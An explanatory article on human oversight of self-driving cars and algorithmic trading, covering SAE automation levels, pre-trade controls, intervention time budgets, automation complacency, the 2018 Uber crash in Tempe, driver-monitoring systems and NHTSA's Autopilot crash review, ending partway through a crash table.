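# Human oversight of self-driving cars and automated trading

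## What it means to supervise a car or a trading algorithm

Human oversight means that at least one person supervises an automated system, usually someone with the authority to change what it does. Cars and financial markets both depend on it. Many new cars can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves while a driver sits behind the wheel, and in some cities taxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. In financial markets, computer programs choose when to buy or sell, at what price and in what quantity. Professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the European Union's financial markets regulator.

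Oversight is effective when a person or an organisation can notice a problem, understand it and change the outcome before harm occurs. It is nominal when a person has the job of supervising but cannot in practice change the outcome. An outsider can hardly tell the two apart while the system works well. The difference depends on what the supervisor can see, which controls they can reach, and how many seconds that takes.

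### What each level of driving automation leaves to the human

The usual vocabulary for cars comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard by SAE International, an association of engineers. It breaks driving into tasks such as steering, controlling speed, watching and responding to the surroundings, and planning manoeuvres. Its six levels divide these tasks, and the job of coping when the machine fails, between the human and the machine.

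| Level | What the system does | What the human must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help | Drive | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drive, and supervise the feature | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 (partial automation) | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road at all times and correct the car | Lane centring together with adaptive cruise control |
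| 3 (conditional automation) | Drives in set conditions | Stay ready, and take over on request | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 (high automation) | Drives within set limits and reaches a safe stop by itself | Nothing | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | Nothing | None on the road |

The biggest change for the human comes between Levels 2 and 3. According to the version of SAE's chart in PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a person in the driver's seat is still driving at Level 2, even with both feet off the pedals, but is not driving at Level 3. A Level 2 car detects hazards only to a limited extent, so the driver must watch for them as well as respond to them. A Level 3 car monitors the road and issues a request when the human needs to take over. In SAE International's example, a traffic-jam feature reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, so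 the car issues a request and the person steers around the wreck.

After such a request, a Level 3 car keeps driving for at least several seconds, though how long people need is a question for experiments. If nobody responds, a separate function may bring the car to a controlled stop in its path. Some Level 3 cars can also pull over by themselves where the shoulder is clear, but they don't qualify as Level 4 because they cannot be relied on to do so everywhere. A Level 4 car must always be able to reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop, when it cannot safely continue a trip. In one of SAE International's examples, a city car with a system failure switches on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help. The car's designers may lock the occupant out of the controls to lower the risk of a crash.

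The levels classify features, not whole cars, so a driver's duty can change during a trip. They also describe the role that designers expect a person to play, not what the person actually does, so someone who ignores the road while cruise control is running still has the role of driver. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that the standard does not match what its audience, from car buyers to policymakers, understands and needs from it, though they concede that a clearly better scheme is hard to propose. This mismatch matters for supervision because a driver who mistakes the level also misunderstands what they are supposed to do.

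### The path of one order

Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on trading in financial instruments, trading is algorithmic when a program sets any feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. A program that only picks the exchange does not count. Some firms make a trader authorise every order before it is sent, but ESMA still considers this algorithmic trading because the program has set the features of the order.

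Suppose a pension fund asks an investment firm to buy 200,000 shares. A trader enters this "parent order" into an execution program. Pre-trade controls, the automatic checks on an order before it reaches the market, compare its total size and value with the firm's limits. If the order is near a limit, a soft block warns the trader. ESMA recommends that overriding this warning take some effort, such as retyping the figures. If the order exceeds the limit, a hard block rejects it. The trader may not lift a hard block or avoid it by splitting the order. Changing the limit requires a review involving the firm's risk and compliance staff.

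The program now splits the parent order into 400 "child orders" of 500 shares and picks a time and price for each. Every child order must pass a price collar, which rejects prices outside a set range, and caps on value and volume. Other limits apply to the number of messages and to repeated automatic execution. Checks on individual child orders would miss a program stuck in a loop, because it could keep sending harmless 500-share orders with no limit on the total. ESMA therefore expects firms to add up the child orders and compare the total with the parent order.

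When a firm reaches the exchange through a broker's connection, the broker runs its own checks, and only the broker may change their settings. Exchanges also have controls, but a firm may not rely on those alone. After the last check, the order enters the market, where it can trade immediately. The firm's monitoring staff follow its trading in real time, and a run of soft blocks should alert them to unusual activity.

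### Approving, watching and setting limits

Three kinds of supervision bear on that one order. What separates them is what happens when the human does nothing.

With approval of each action, nothing happens until a person agrees. The trader who releases the parent order has this role. Such approval suits decisions that are few and slow. If the same trader had to approve all 400 child orders within an hour, one would come up every nine seconds, and the trader would soon be approving them out of habit. A car cannot wait for permission to turn its wheel, but remote staff do sometimes answer single questions that determine what a driverless car does next. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one case in Austin. A driverless Waymo car had stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent a question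 about whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", although the red lights were flashing, and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash, but the car had stopped correctly and the human answer set it moving again. This is why it makes sense that *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for research on oversight, includes the risks of human intervention among those that good oversight reduces.

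Some supervisors watch a system that keeps running unless they step in to stop it. Drivers of Level 2 cars and monitoring staff at trading firms work this way. They have to notice a rare fault during hours of normal operation, with no on-screen prompt when a decision is needed.

People can supervise a system by setting limits before it starts, such as a hard block or the boundary of the area in which a Level 4 car may drive. These limits apply at machine speed, whether or not anyone is on duty, but they only prevent errors that someone foresaw. A cap on order size, for example, will not stop an order for the wrong share if its size is within the cap.

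### The time budget

Whether a person can step in at all depends on a sum. The time budget is the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment at which action can prevent harm. Intervention works only if

**time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time to take effect < time to harm.**

If a Level 2 car travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) fails to detect a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead, it will reach the lorry in 5 seconds at constant speed. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, takes about 64 metres, so the driver must start braking within about 86 metres. The car covers that distance in 2.9 seconds, which is the driver's time budget for noticing the danger, deciding to brake and pressing the pedal.

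Suppose a trading program is stuck in a loop and sends 100 orders a second, each worth €10,000. If they all trade, the firm's position grows by €1 million every second. If the firm can absorb €5 million, it has 5 seconds to intervene, about as long as the driver has. A far slower fault on the same desk occurs when a trader types 200,000 shares instead of 20,000 and the program buys them evenly over an hour. The program reaches the correct amount after six minutes, and the damage begins only after that. The table gives illustrative values for the inequality, in seconds.

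| | Attentive driver | Distracted driver | Trader, looping program | Trader, mistyped order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5 | 5 |
| Understand | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30 | 30 |
| Decide | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 | 10 |
| Act | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Take effect | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **3.8** | **5.3** | **47.5** | **47.5** |
| **Time to harm** | **5** | **5** | **5** | **360** |

The attentive driver stops 35 metres short of the lorry, but a glance away that delays noticing it by a second and a half leads to a collision at about 43 km/h. The trader is equally competent in both cases, but catches the mistyped order with five minutes to spare and the loop far too late. By the time the cancellation works, the loop has bought €47.5 million of shares. Even if the trader took a quarter of the time, the firm would end up with more than double its limit.

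A single order at an absurd price can trade within milliseconds of reaching the exchange. No person can react that fast, so only a check that runs before the order is sent can prevent the harm. Stop controls such as kill switches, which cancel open orders and block new ones, shorten the last steps of a human response but don't help people notice or understand the problem.

### Two accounts of real oversight

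The inequality is a necessary condition for a rescue, but it doesn't settle what else a supervisor needs or whether control requires a supervisor to be present. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed different answers.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) started from the debate on autonomous weapons and extended their account to self-driving cars. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough for control, since a person in that position might just press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for control. The first, tracking, means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, and would behave differently if these were different. They illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies almost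 perfectly by detecting snow in the background. A car that braked for pedestrians only where it detected a painted crossing would fail in the same way, even if it had a good record on streets with crossings.

The other condition, tracing, requires that at least a single person in the design or use of the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition. A trading firm could easily have the same gap between its developers and its traders.

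On this account, people can control a system without being near it or acting while it operates. The reasons that a car tracks may be those of legislators and engineers, and a city can improve tracking without changing the car, for example by giving automated vehicles a separate lane.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, put the individual supervisor at the centre. They take the purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

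- **Causal power:** the person can really change the system or its effects. A broken stop button is only a pseudo-option.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation to see the risk and to know which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. Exhaustion or sheer boredom can take this away.
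- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk. A trader whose bonus depends on a program's output has a motive to leave it running.

They argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective supervisor is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. Time pressure, which amounts to the time budget, enters their account twice. A few seconds' warning may be too short for understanding, and if the option to override lasts only a split second, the supervisor also loses causal power.

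Both accounts are conceptual and leave some judgments to others. Sterz and colleagues do not settle how effective oversight must be in a given setting, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about whose reasons count. Certifying a particular car or trading desk under either account would also require evidence of how its people and machines behave.

The accounts can also disagree about a single case. Suppose one employee watches forty driverless taxis on screens at night, with a working stop button for each. The cars obey the traffic rules, yield to pedestrians and pull over when a sensor fails. The engineer who approved them knows their limits and accepts responsibility for what they do. After months without incident, the employee's mind wanders. Sterz and colleagues use almost this example, a fleet so dull to oversee that a normal person cannot stay attentive,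 and conclude that the oversight is ineffective because the overseer lacks self-control. By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's standard, the taxis may still be under meaningful human control, since they track the relevant reasons and their behaviour can be traced back to the engineer.

The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because one assesses a person and the other a whole system, and Sterz and colleagues allow that their conditions could also apply to an engineer. They still differ in practice, since under the first verdict the company has to redesign the employee's job, while under the second it might simply abolish the post. The choice depends on whether the employee is needed to keep the taxis safe. If the engineer approved the taxis on the assumption that someone would press the button whenever a car misjudged a flooded road, the tracing condition is in doubt too,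 because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require that people along the chain are able and motivated in practice to do their part.

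## Why people stop watching a system that rarely fails

Psychologists were studying people who monitor reliable automated systems long before anyone had to watch a fleet of driverless taxis. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers may see human operators as unreliable and try to replace them with automation. The operators keep the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and they also have to check that the rest of the system is running properly. They lose the easy, regular work, which kept them alert and in practice, but still have to handle the rare emergencies.

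A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person does, then asks a person to check that it is working well. If the computer is faster and takes more into account, nobody can check its decisions in real time, and a supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

### How a supervisor falls out of the loop

Supervisors are out of the loop when they no longer follow what the system is doing and so cannot step in effectively. Several processes cause this, some within an hour and others over years.

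Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare signal, fades within a single shift. Bainbridge, citing experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm should detect unlikely faults, though someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

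Watching is also harder work than it looks. In one experiment, people spent 40 minutes in a simulated partially automated car, looking out for hazards the automation might fail to handle. They detected fewer hazards as time went on, and did worse when the monitoring was more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress, which fits the theory that sustained watching uses up a limited supply of attention.

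Complacency takes longer to develop, but once it has, it can affect a shift from the first minute. In this field, complacency means checking a system too little, usually because it has seldom failed, and doesn't imply laziness. Someone who has looked up a thousand times and found nothing wrong can reasonably expect to find nothing wrong the next time, and a phone is more interesting to look at.

A supervisor who does look up still needs situation awareness, an up-to-date picture of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over from automation in a hurry must act on minimal information, without that preparation. Similarly, a driver who looks up from a phone has a few seconds to work out what is happening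 and respond.

Practised skill fades when people don't use it. According to Bainbridge, the fine points go first, such as how strongly to move a control and when. Experienced plant operators can bring a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while beginners overshoot in both directions. A skilled person who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual at a time when they have less. The studies she cites for this compare experienced with inexperienced operators, so they show how much skill could be lost but don't measure how quickly people lose it under automation.

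Her remedies include regular simulator practice and a short period of manual control in every shift. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, as many road emergencies do, she advised designers to provide a reliable automatic response whatever the cost. If they cannot, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the process at all.

### What the experiments measured

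Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested complacency experimentally in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

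After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. The constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so predictability seems to have mattered too, not just reliability itself, as the popular version of the finding has it. Separate research found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. US accident investigators cite it in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

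When monitoring was their only task, participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' study detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This seems to conflict with the simulated drive, where people only had to watch but got worse at it. However, searching a road scene for hazards may be harder than checking a few instruments, and the flight sessions lasted only about as long as Bainbridge's half-hour limit. In a simulated air traffic control task, the results did not support researchers' expectation that people would be less alert and detect conflicts less efficiently when a computer aid helped them.

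Studies of drivers provide more evidence about where people look and what they do than about which failures they miss. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, found that drivers kept their eyes on the road in manual mode but looked at the car's built-in display for long periods in automated mode. A review by Cunningham and Regan, summarised in *Buzz Buzz* (2026), found that drivers also tend to take up other tasks under automation on real roads, and attributed this partly to monotony and boredom. Neither result gives the share of failures that supervisors miss, which determines whether better automation makes them safer.

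### When better software prevents no more accidents

The failures that cause harm are those that the automation makes and the human then misses:

**unhandled failures per hour = failures per hour × share that the human misses.**

Suppose a car's software fails once every 100 hours and its driver misses 5% of the failures. A new version fails once every 1,000 hours, but the driver has come to trust it and now misses 50%. The table shows what these invented figures imply for 10,000 hours of driving.

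| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 10 |
| Share missed | 5% | 50% |
| Failures caught | 95 | 5 |
| **Failures missed** | **5** | **5** |

Suppose a self-driving car's software fails once every 100 hours and the driver catches 95% of the failures. If the software improves to one failure every 1,000 hours but the driver then catches only half, one failure still goes unhandled every 2,000 hours, so the car is no safer. A company that judges progress by how often drivers step in would not notice, because interventions fall from 95 to 5 per 10,000 hours. The driver also gets far less practice. At 300 hours of driving a year, failures go from three a year to about one every three years.

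If the driver stopped watching altogether, the new version would have an unhandled failure every 1,000 hours, making it twice as dangerous as the old one. Once the software fails less than once every 2,000 hours, the car is safer than it was at the start even if the driver misses every failure. The difficult stage comes before that, when failures are rare enough that the driver stops paying attention but still common enough that someone needs to.

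To find out whether real supervisors behave like this, researchers would have to count the failures that nobody noticed, which do not appear in any tally of takeovers. They could replay sensor recordings to find when the software went wrong, check video of the driver's eyes at those moments, and compare the share of failures that drivers missed across software versions with different failure rates. Assigning the versions at random and following the same drivers for months would help separate the effect of reliability from differences between people.

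This would take a lot of driving, since 10,000 hours with the new version yield only about ten failures. But the predictions differ greatly. Drivers who behave as in the example would miss about five of the ten, while drivers who still miss only 5% would miss one failure every 20,000 hours. Researchers could stage extra failures to get results sooner, but Bainbridge warned that people then stop trusting the system, which would change the behaviour under study.

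### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h on a route the company had mapped in advance, with one operator behind the wheel. There was no crosswalk there, but the street was lit and nothing blocked the operator's view.

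According to the NTSB's reconstruction from the car's data, the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. It kept tracking her but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
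| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so a person walking steadily across the road kept reappearing in the data as a new object with no history of movement. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them.

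The software planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds, the car could no longer steer around her or stop in time. At 7 metres per second squared, the hardest braking Uber allowed its software, the car needed about 27 metres to stop and had about 22. When an emergency called for harder braking than this, Uber had programmed the software to hold back the brakes for one second while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent and needless manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

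After the delay, the software would brake at its limit only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently, even though hard braking might have made the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

The car, a Volvo XC90, came equipped to warn the driver and brake automatically for pedestrians, but these functions switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed ideal sensors, but the British testing body Thatcham Research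 got broadly similar results on a closed track. In those tests, a standard XC90 either avoided a moving dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting off, and records show her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes or so, she looked down 23 times. Her final glance down began about 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, whereas this operator had about one. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked only after it.

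About 19 minutes earlier, the software had sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the same operator had taken manual control within 3 seconds. One response proves little about alarms in general, but it suggests that an alert can bring even a distracted person back to the task. Even so, if the software had sounded an alert when it recognised the emergency, a 3-second response would have been too slow.

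### The operator's lapse and the company's design

The operator broke Uber's ban on phones at the wheel. Uber had covered the ban in the first week of her three-week training course and could dismiss people for violating it. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and prosecutors later charged her.

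Complacency explains her behaviour better than a decline in vigilance does, because the streaming began before the car reached a public road. The NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of complacency. Her longest look away from the road came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch, and nothing happened.

Uber had designed a job in which such a lapse could kill someone. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat ready to take over while the other watched the car's planned path on a laptop and made notes. Uber then gave both tasks to one person, on the grounds that a new tablet made the notes easier. The change also allowed it to put more cars on the road. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet and had no colleague to spot a hazard or object to phone use. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such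 as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people.

Uber could have checked on its operators, because every test car had a camera facing the driver's seat. Supervisors seldom looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, in eleven months they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. They retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of this operator before the crash. Uber had given her an award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

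An attentive operator would probably have saved the woman's life that night. But Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, and with so many people doing a monotonous job, another would have looked away at a bad moment sooner or later. Firing careless operators would not have restored the factory braking, the second person in the car or the checks on other operators. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

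### How well test drivers can do

Defenders of human test drivers can fairly object that Tempe shows what happens when a company neglects its operators, and that people with good training, regular breaks and someone checking on them can do the job well. Uber's record offers some support. Between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting Tempe, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle struck the test car in 33 of these, and a passer-by vandalised it in two. In one of the other two, the test car struck a bent bollard. In the second, the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The test cars carried two people for most of that period.

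A count of crashes doesn't give a crash rate without the hours driven, though, and it leaves out lapses that happened to end well. The operator's 26.5 seconds of looking down would not have appeared in it if no crash had followed. The count also doesn't show how often operators had to intervene to prevent a crash and how often the software needed no intervention.

Parasuraman and colleagues provide better evidence for the objection. They found that people with nothing else to do detected failures efficiently. This supports giving the driver a single task, as Uber did when it resumed testing in December 2018. The person in the driver's seat now only watched the road and stood ready to take over, while a colleague took notes and acted as a second observer. Uber also cut the maximum time at the wheel from ten hours to four per shift, with a compulsory break after two. A new camera system sounded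 a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video.

The NTSB said that the second operator and the live monitoring began to address the weaknesses in oversight. It is harder to judge how well they worked, because when the agency published its findings Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 40 km/h. Operators could also go two hours between compulsory breaks, while Bainbridge thought people could watch effectively for only half an hour when little happens, so keeping them attentive depends heavily on the second operator and the chime.

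These measures cost money, as Bainbridge expected when she suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. A company testing a few dozen cars can pay for a second person in each and a supervisor to review the video. When someone drives their own Level 2 car to work alone, only the car can detect that they have stopped watching.

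## How cars check that the driver is paying attention

A privately owned Level 2 car relies on a driver-monitoring system for the checks that a second operator and a supervisor with video carry out in a test fleet. Sensors track the driver's hands, head or eyes. If the readings meet the system's criteria for inattention, it issues a series of warnings and can eventually slow the car and lock the Level 2 feature. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) note in *Finding windows of opportunity*, a study of how drivers adapt to these systems, that no car on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. Because the system infers attention from behaviour, drivers can often satisfy it without paying attention.

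### What each sensor misses

A torque sensor measures turning force on the steering wheel. The 2020 Tesla Model 3 that Mueller and colleagues studied relied on one to check on drivers using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. The car also had a driver-facing camera, but Autopilot did not yet use it for monitoring. About half of the warnings in the study came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough, according to *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. A driver could also stop a warning by tapping the turn-signal stalk or toggling a dial on the wheel, neither of which requires looking at the road.

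Other cars use capacitive sensors, which respond to touch, or cameras that track the head or eyes. Each corrects some errors and leaves others.

| Sensor | What it measures | Attentive driver it may flag | Inattentive driver it may pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Turning force | Holds the wheel still | Nudges the wheel while reading a phone |
| Capacitive wheel | Touch | Keeps hands just off the wheel | Holds the wheel and looks down |
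| Head-tracking camera | Direction of the face | Turns to check a blind spot | Lowers only the eyes |
| Eye-tracking camera | Direction of gaze | Wears glasses that hide the eyes | Looks at the road without taking it in |

The inattentive driver in the last row of the table is the hardest to detect, and adding more sensors doesn't solve the problem. A driver whose vigilance has faded can still have their eyes forward and their hands on the wheel, and would pass every sensor check in the table. Monitoring can rule out some kinds of inattention, mainly using a phone or eating, but it cannot confirm that a driver would notice a stationary lorry.

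Many systems miss even the kinds of inattention that a sensor could catch. For *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), IIHS engineers tested 14 systems by covering the camera lens, hiding the driver's face, and having the driver look down or take their hands off the wheel. In cars that allow hands-free driving, they also had the driver hold a foam block about the size of a phone. No system detected everything it should have. Ford's two systems came closest. They issued an alert immediately when the lens or the driver's face was covered, but did not detect that the driver's hands were full. BMW's system did not respond to a covered lens, and the Mercedes-Benz system had no driver-facing camera.

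### From a flashing icon to a locked feature

Once the readings suggest that the driver has stopped supervising, a timer starts. In the Model 3 that Mueller and colleagues studied, the car first silently displayed a small icon of grey hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and a written instruction to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did nothing, the hands turned red, the light flashed faster and a short tone sounded, followed at the next stage by two tones. At the last stage, the car showed large red hands in the middle of the display, sounded a continuous tone and slowed down. Autopilot's steering was then unavailable for the rest of the trip. The timing depended on traffic and the driver's behavior, and the sequence could skip its early stages.

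Designers make the first warnings gentle because a loud alarm annoys people and may startle a driver into swerving or braking hard. But a driver who is looking elsewhere can easily miss a silent icon, especially in a Model 3, where the only display is in the middle of the dashboard. Adding sound or vibration makes a response more likely. If the driver ignores the warnings or cannot respond, the car slows down, and most systems keep it centred in its lane as it slows. Some cars also call for help, since stopping in a live lane is itself dangerous.

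IIHS wants two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds of the driver looking away or becoming unready to steer. By 20 seconds the car should add a third kind of alert or start an emergency slowdown, and by 35 seconds it should be slowing either way. It should then call for help and keep the feature off for the rest of the drive. Lexus Teammate gave alerts after 4 seconds and began slowing after 16, well within these limits. Seven of the 14 systems tested had not given two kinds of alert after 15 seconds.

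Even the IIHS limits are long compared with the time a driver has to react in an emergency. At 108 km/h a car covers 300 metres in 10 seconds and more than a kilometre in 35, while the driver approaching the stationary lorry in the earlier example had 2.9 seconds to start braking. If that driver looks down just before the lorry comes into view, a system can meet the IIHS limits without warning them in time. Monitoring mostly protects people by reducing the share of the trip that drivers spend looking away. A much shorter timer would help more in an emergency, but it would also go off whenever a driver checked a mirror for slightly too long.

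IIHS rated one system acceptable overall, two marginal and eleven poor. The table, from the institute's page on *partial automation safeguards*, shows how uneven some of their results were.

| System | Monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| GM Super Cruise | Poor | Good | Good | Marginal |
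| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal | Marginal |
| Ford BlueCruise | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor |
| Mercedes-Benz Active Distance Assist | Marginal | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Marginal | Poor |

The overall rating also covers matters outside monitoring, which is why Ford's did so badly. For instance, a car should not offer partial automation when the driver has unbuckled the seat belt or switched off automatic emergency braking. At least one system did well in each category, but no car combined all the better designs. The ratings apply to particular models and software versions, and the Tesla versions predate the recall of December 2023. They also measure how a car responds to a tester who follows a script, whereas ordinary owners have months to learn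 what their car lets them do.

### Drivers learn the timer

Several studies have followed people during their first month with partial automation. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) gave ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist. According to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, after a month the volunteers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using Pilot Assist as they were at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

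A second Volvo study followed 29 people in three groups, each with a different version of the software. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Distraction increased during the month in the first two groups. In the third, whose cars had improved attention reminders, it stayed level, with drivers distracted more than 30% of the time. But by then the researchers had also changed how they recruited people, taking only those who drove a lot on highways, and they said they could not attribute the differences between the groups to the software.

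Mueller and colleagues looked more closely at the warnings. Their 14 drivers, 12 of them men, had never used partial automation and received an hour and a half of training. Over the next month, they together drove just over 12,000 miles (about 19,000 km) with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every five kilometres. They usually responded within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated because the driver responded too slowly, and 16 of these ended in a lockout.

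Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial warnings per mile rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Escalations fell because the drivers learned to respond faster, and a manufacturer could present that drop as proof that its warnings work. But the drivers also learned how long they could ignore the road before the car did something they disliked. They spent more of the time around each warning looking away from the road, doing other things or driving with both hands off the wheel, and they took their hands off again sooner after a warning stopped.

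The same could happen with a camera system that warns the driver after 10 seconds of looking away and resets the timer as soon as the driver looks up. A driver who repeatedly looked down for nine seconds and up for one would never trigger a warning, despite looking away 90% of the time. One remedy is to add up the time spent looking away over several minutes, so that frequent short lapses count too. IIHS notes that the danger of such a pattern is hard to measure. Longer lapses raise the odds of a crash, but if short ones come often enough, the glances up between them may do little to keep the driver aware of the road.

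Fourteen drivers are too few to show how common this behaviour is, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Losing Autopilot for the rest of a trip evidently did not deter that driver from doing the same thing again. For most of the group, though, the study found that warnings with consequences change behaviour quickly. If the sensor accepts a nudge of the wheel, drivers learn from the warnings to nudge the wheel, and it seems reasonable to hope that they would learn a more useful habit if the sensor used a better test.

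### What investigators found in 956 Autopilot crashes

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 after Teslas crashed at scenes where police and other emergency crews were working. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22002, in June 2022. It had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it published *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use in each crash, but some of these allegations were wrong.

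| NHTSA's classification | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off the steering by accident, while speed control stayed on | 111 | 0 |
| Car was using the test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Indeterminate | 131 | 4 |
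| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| **Total** | **956** | **29** |

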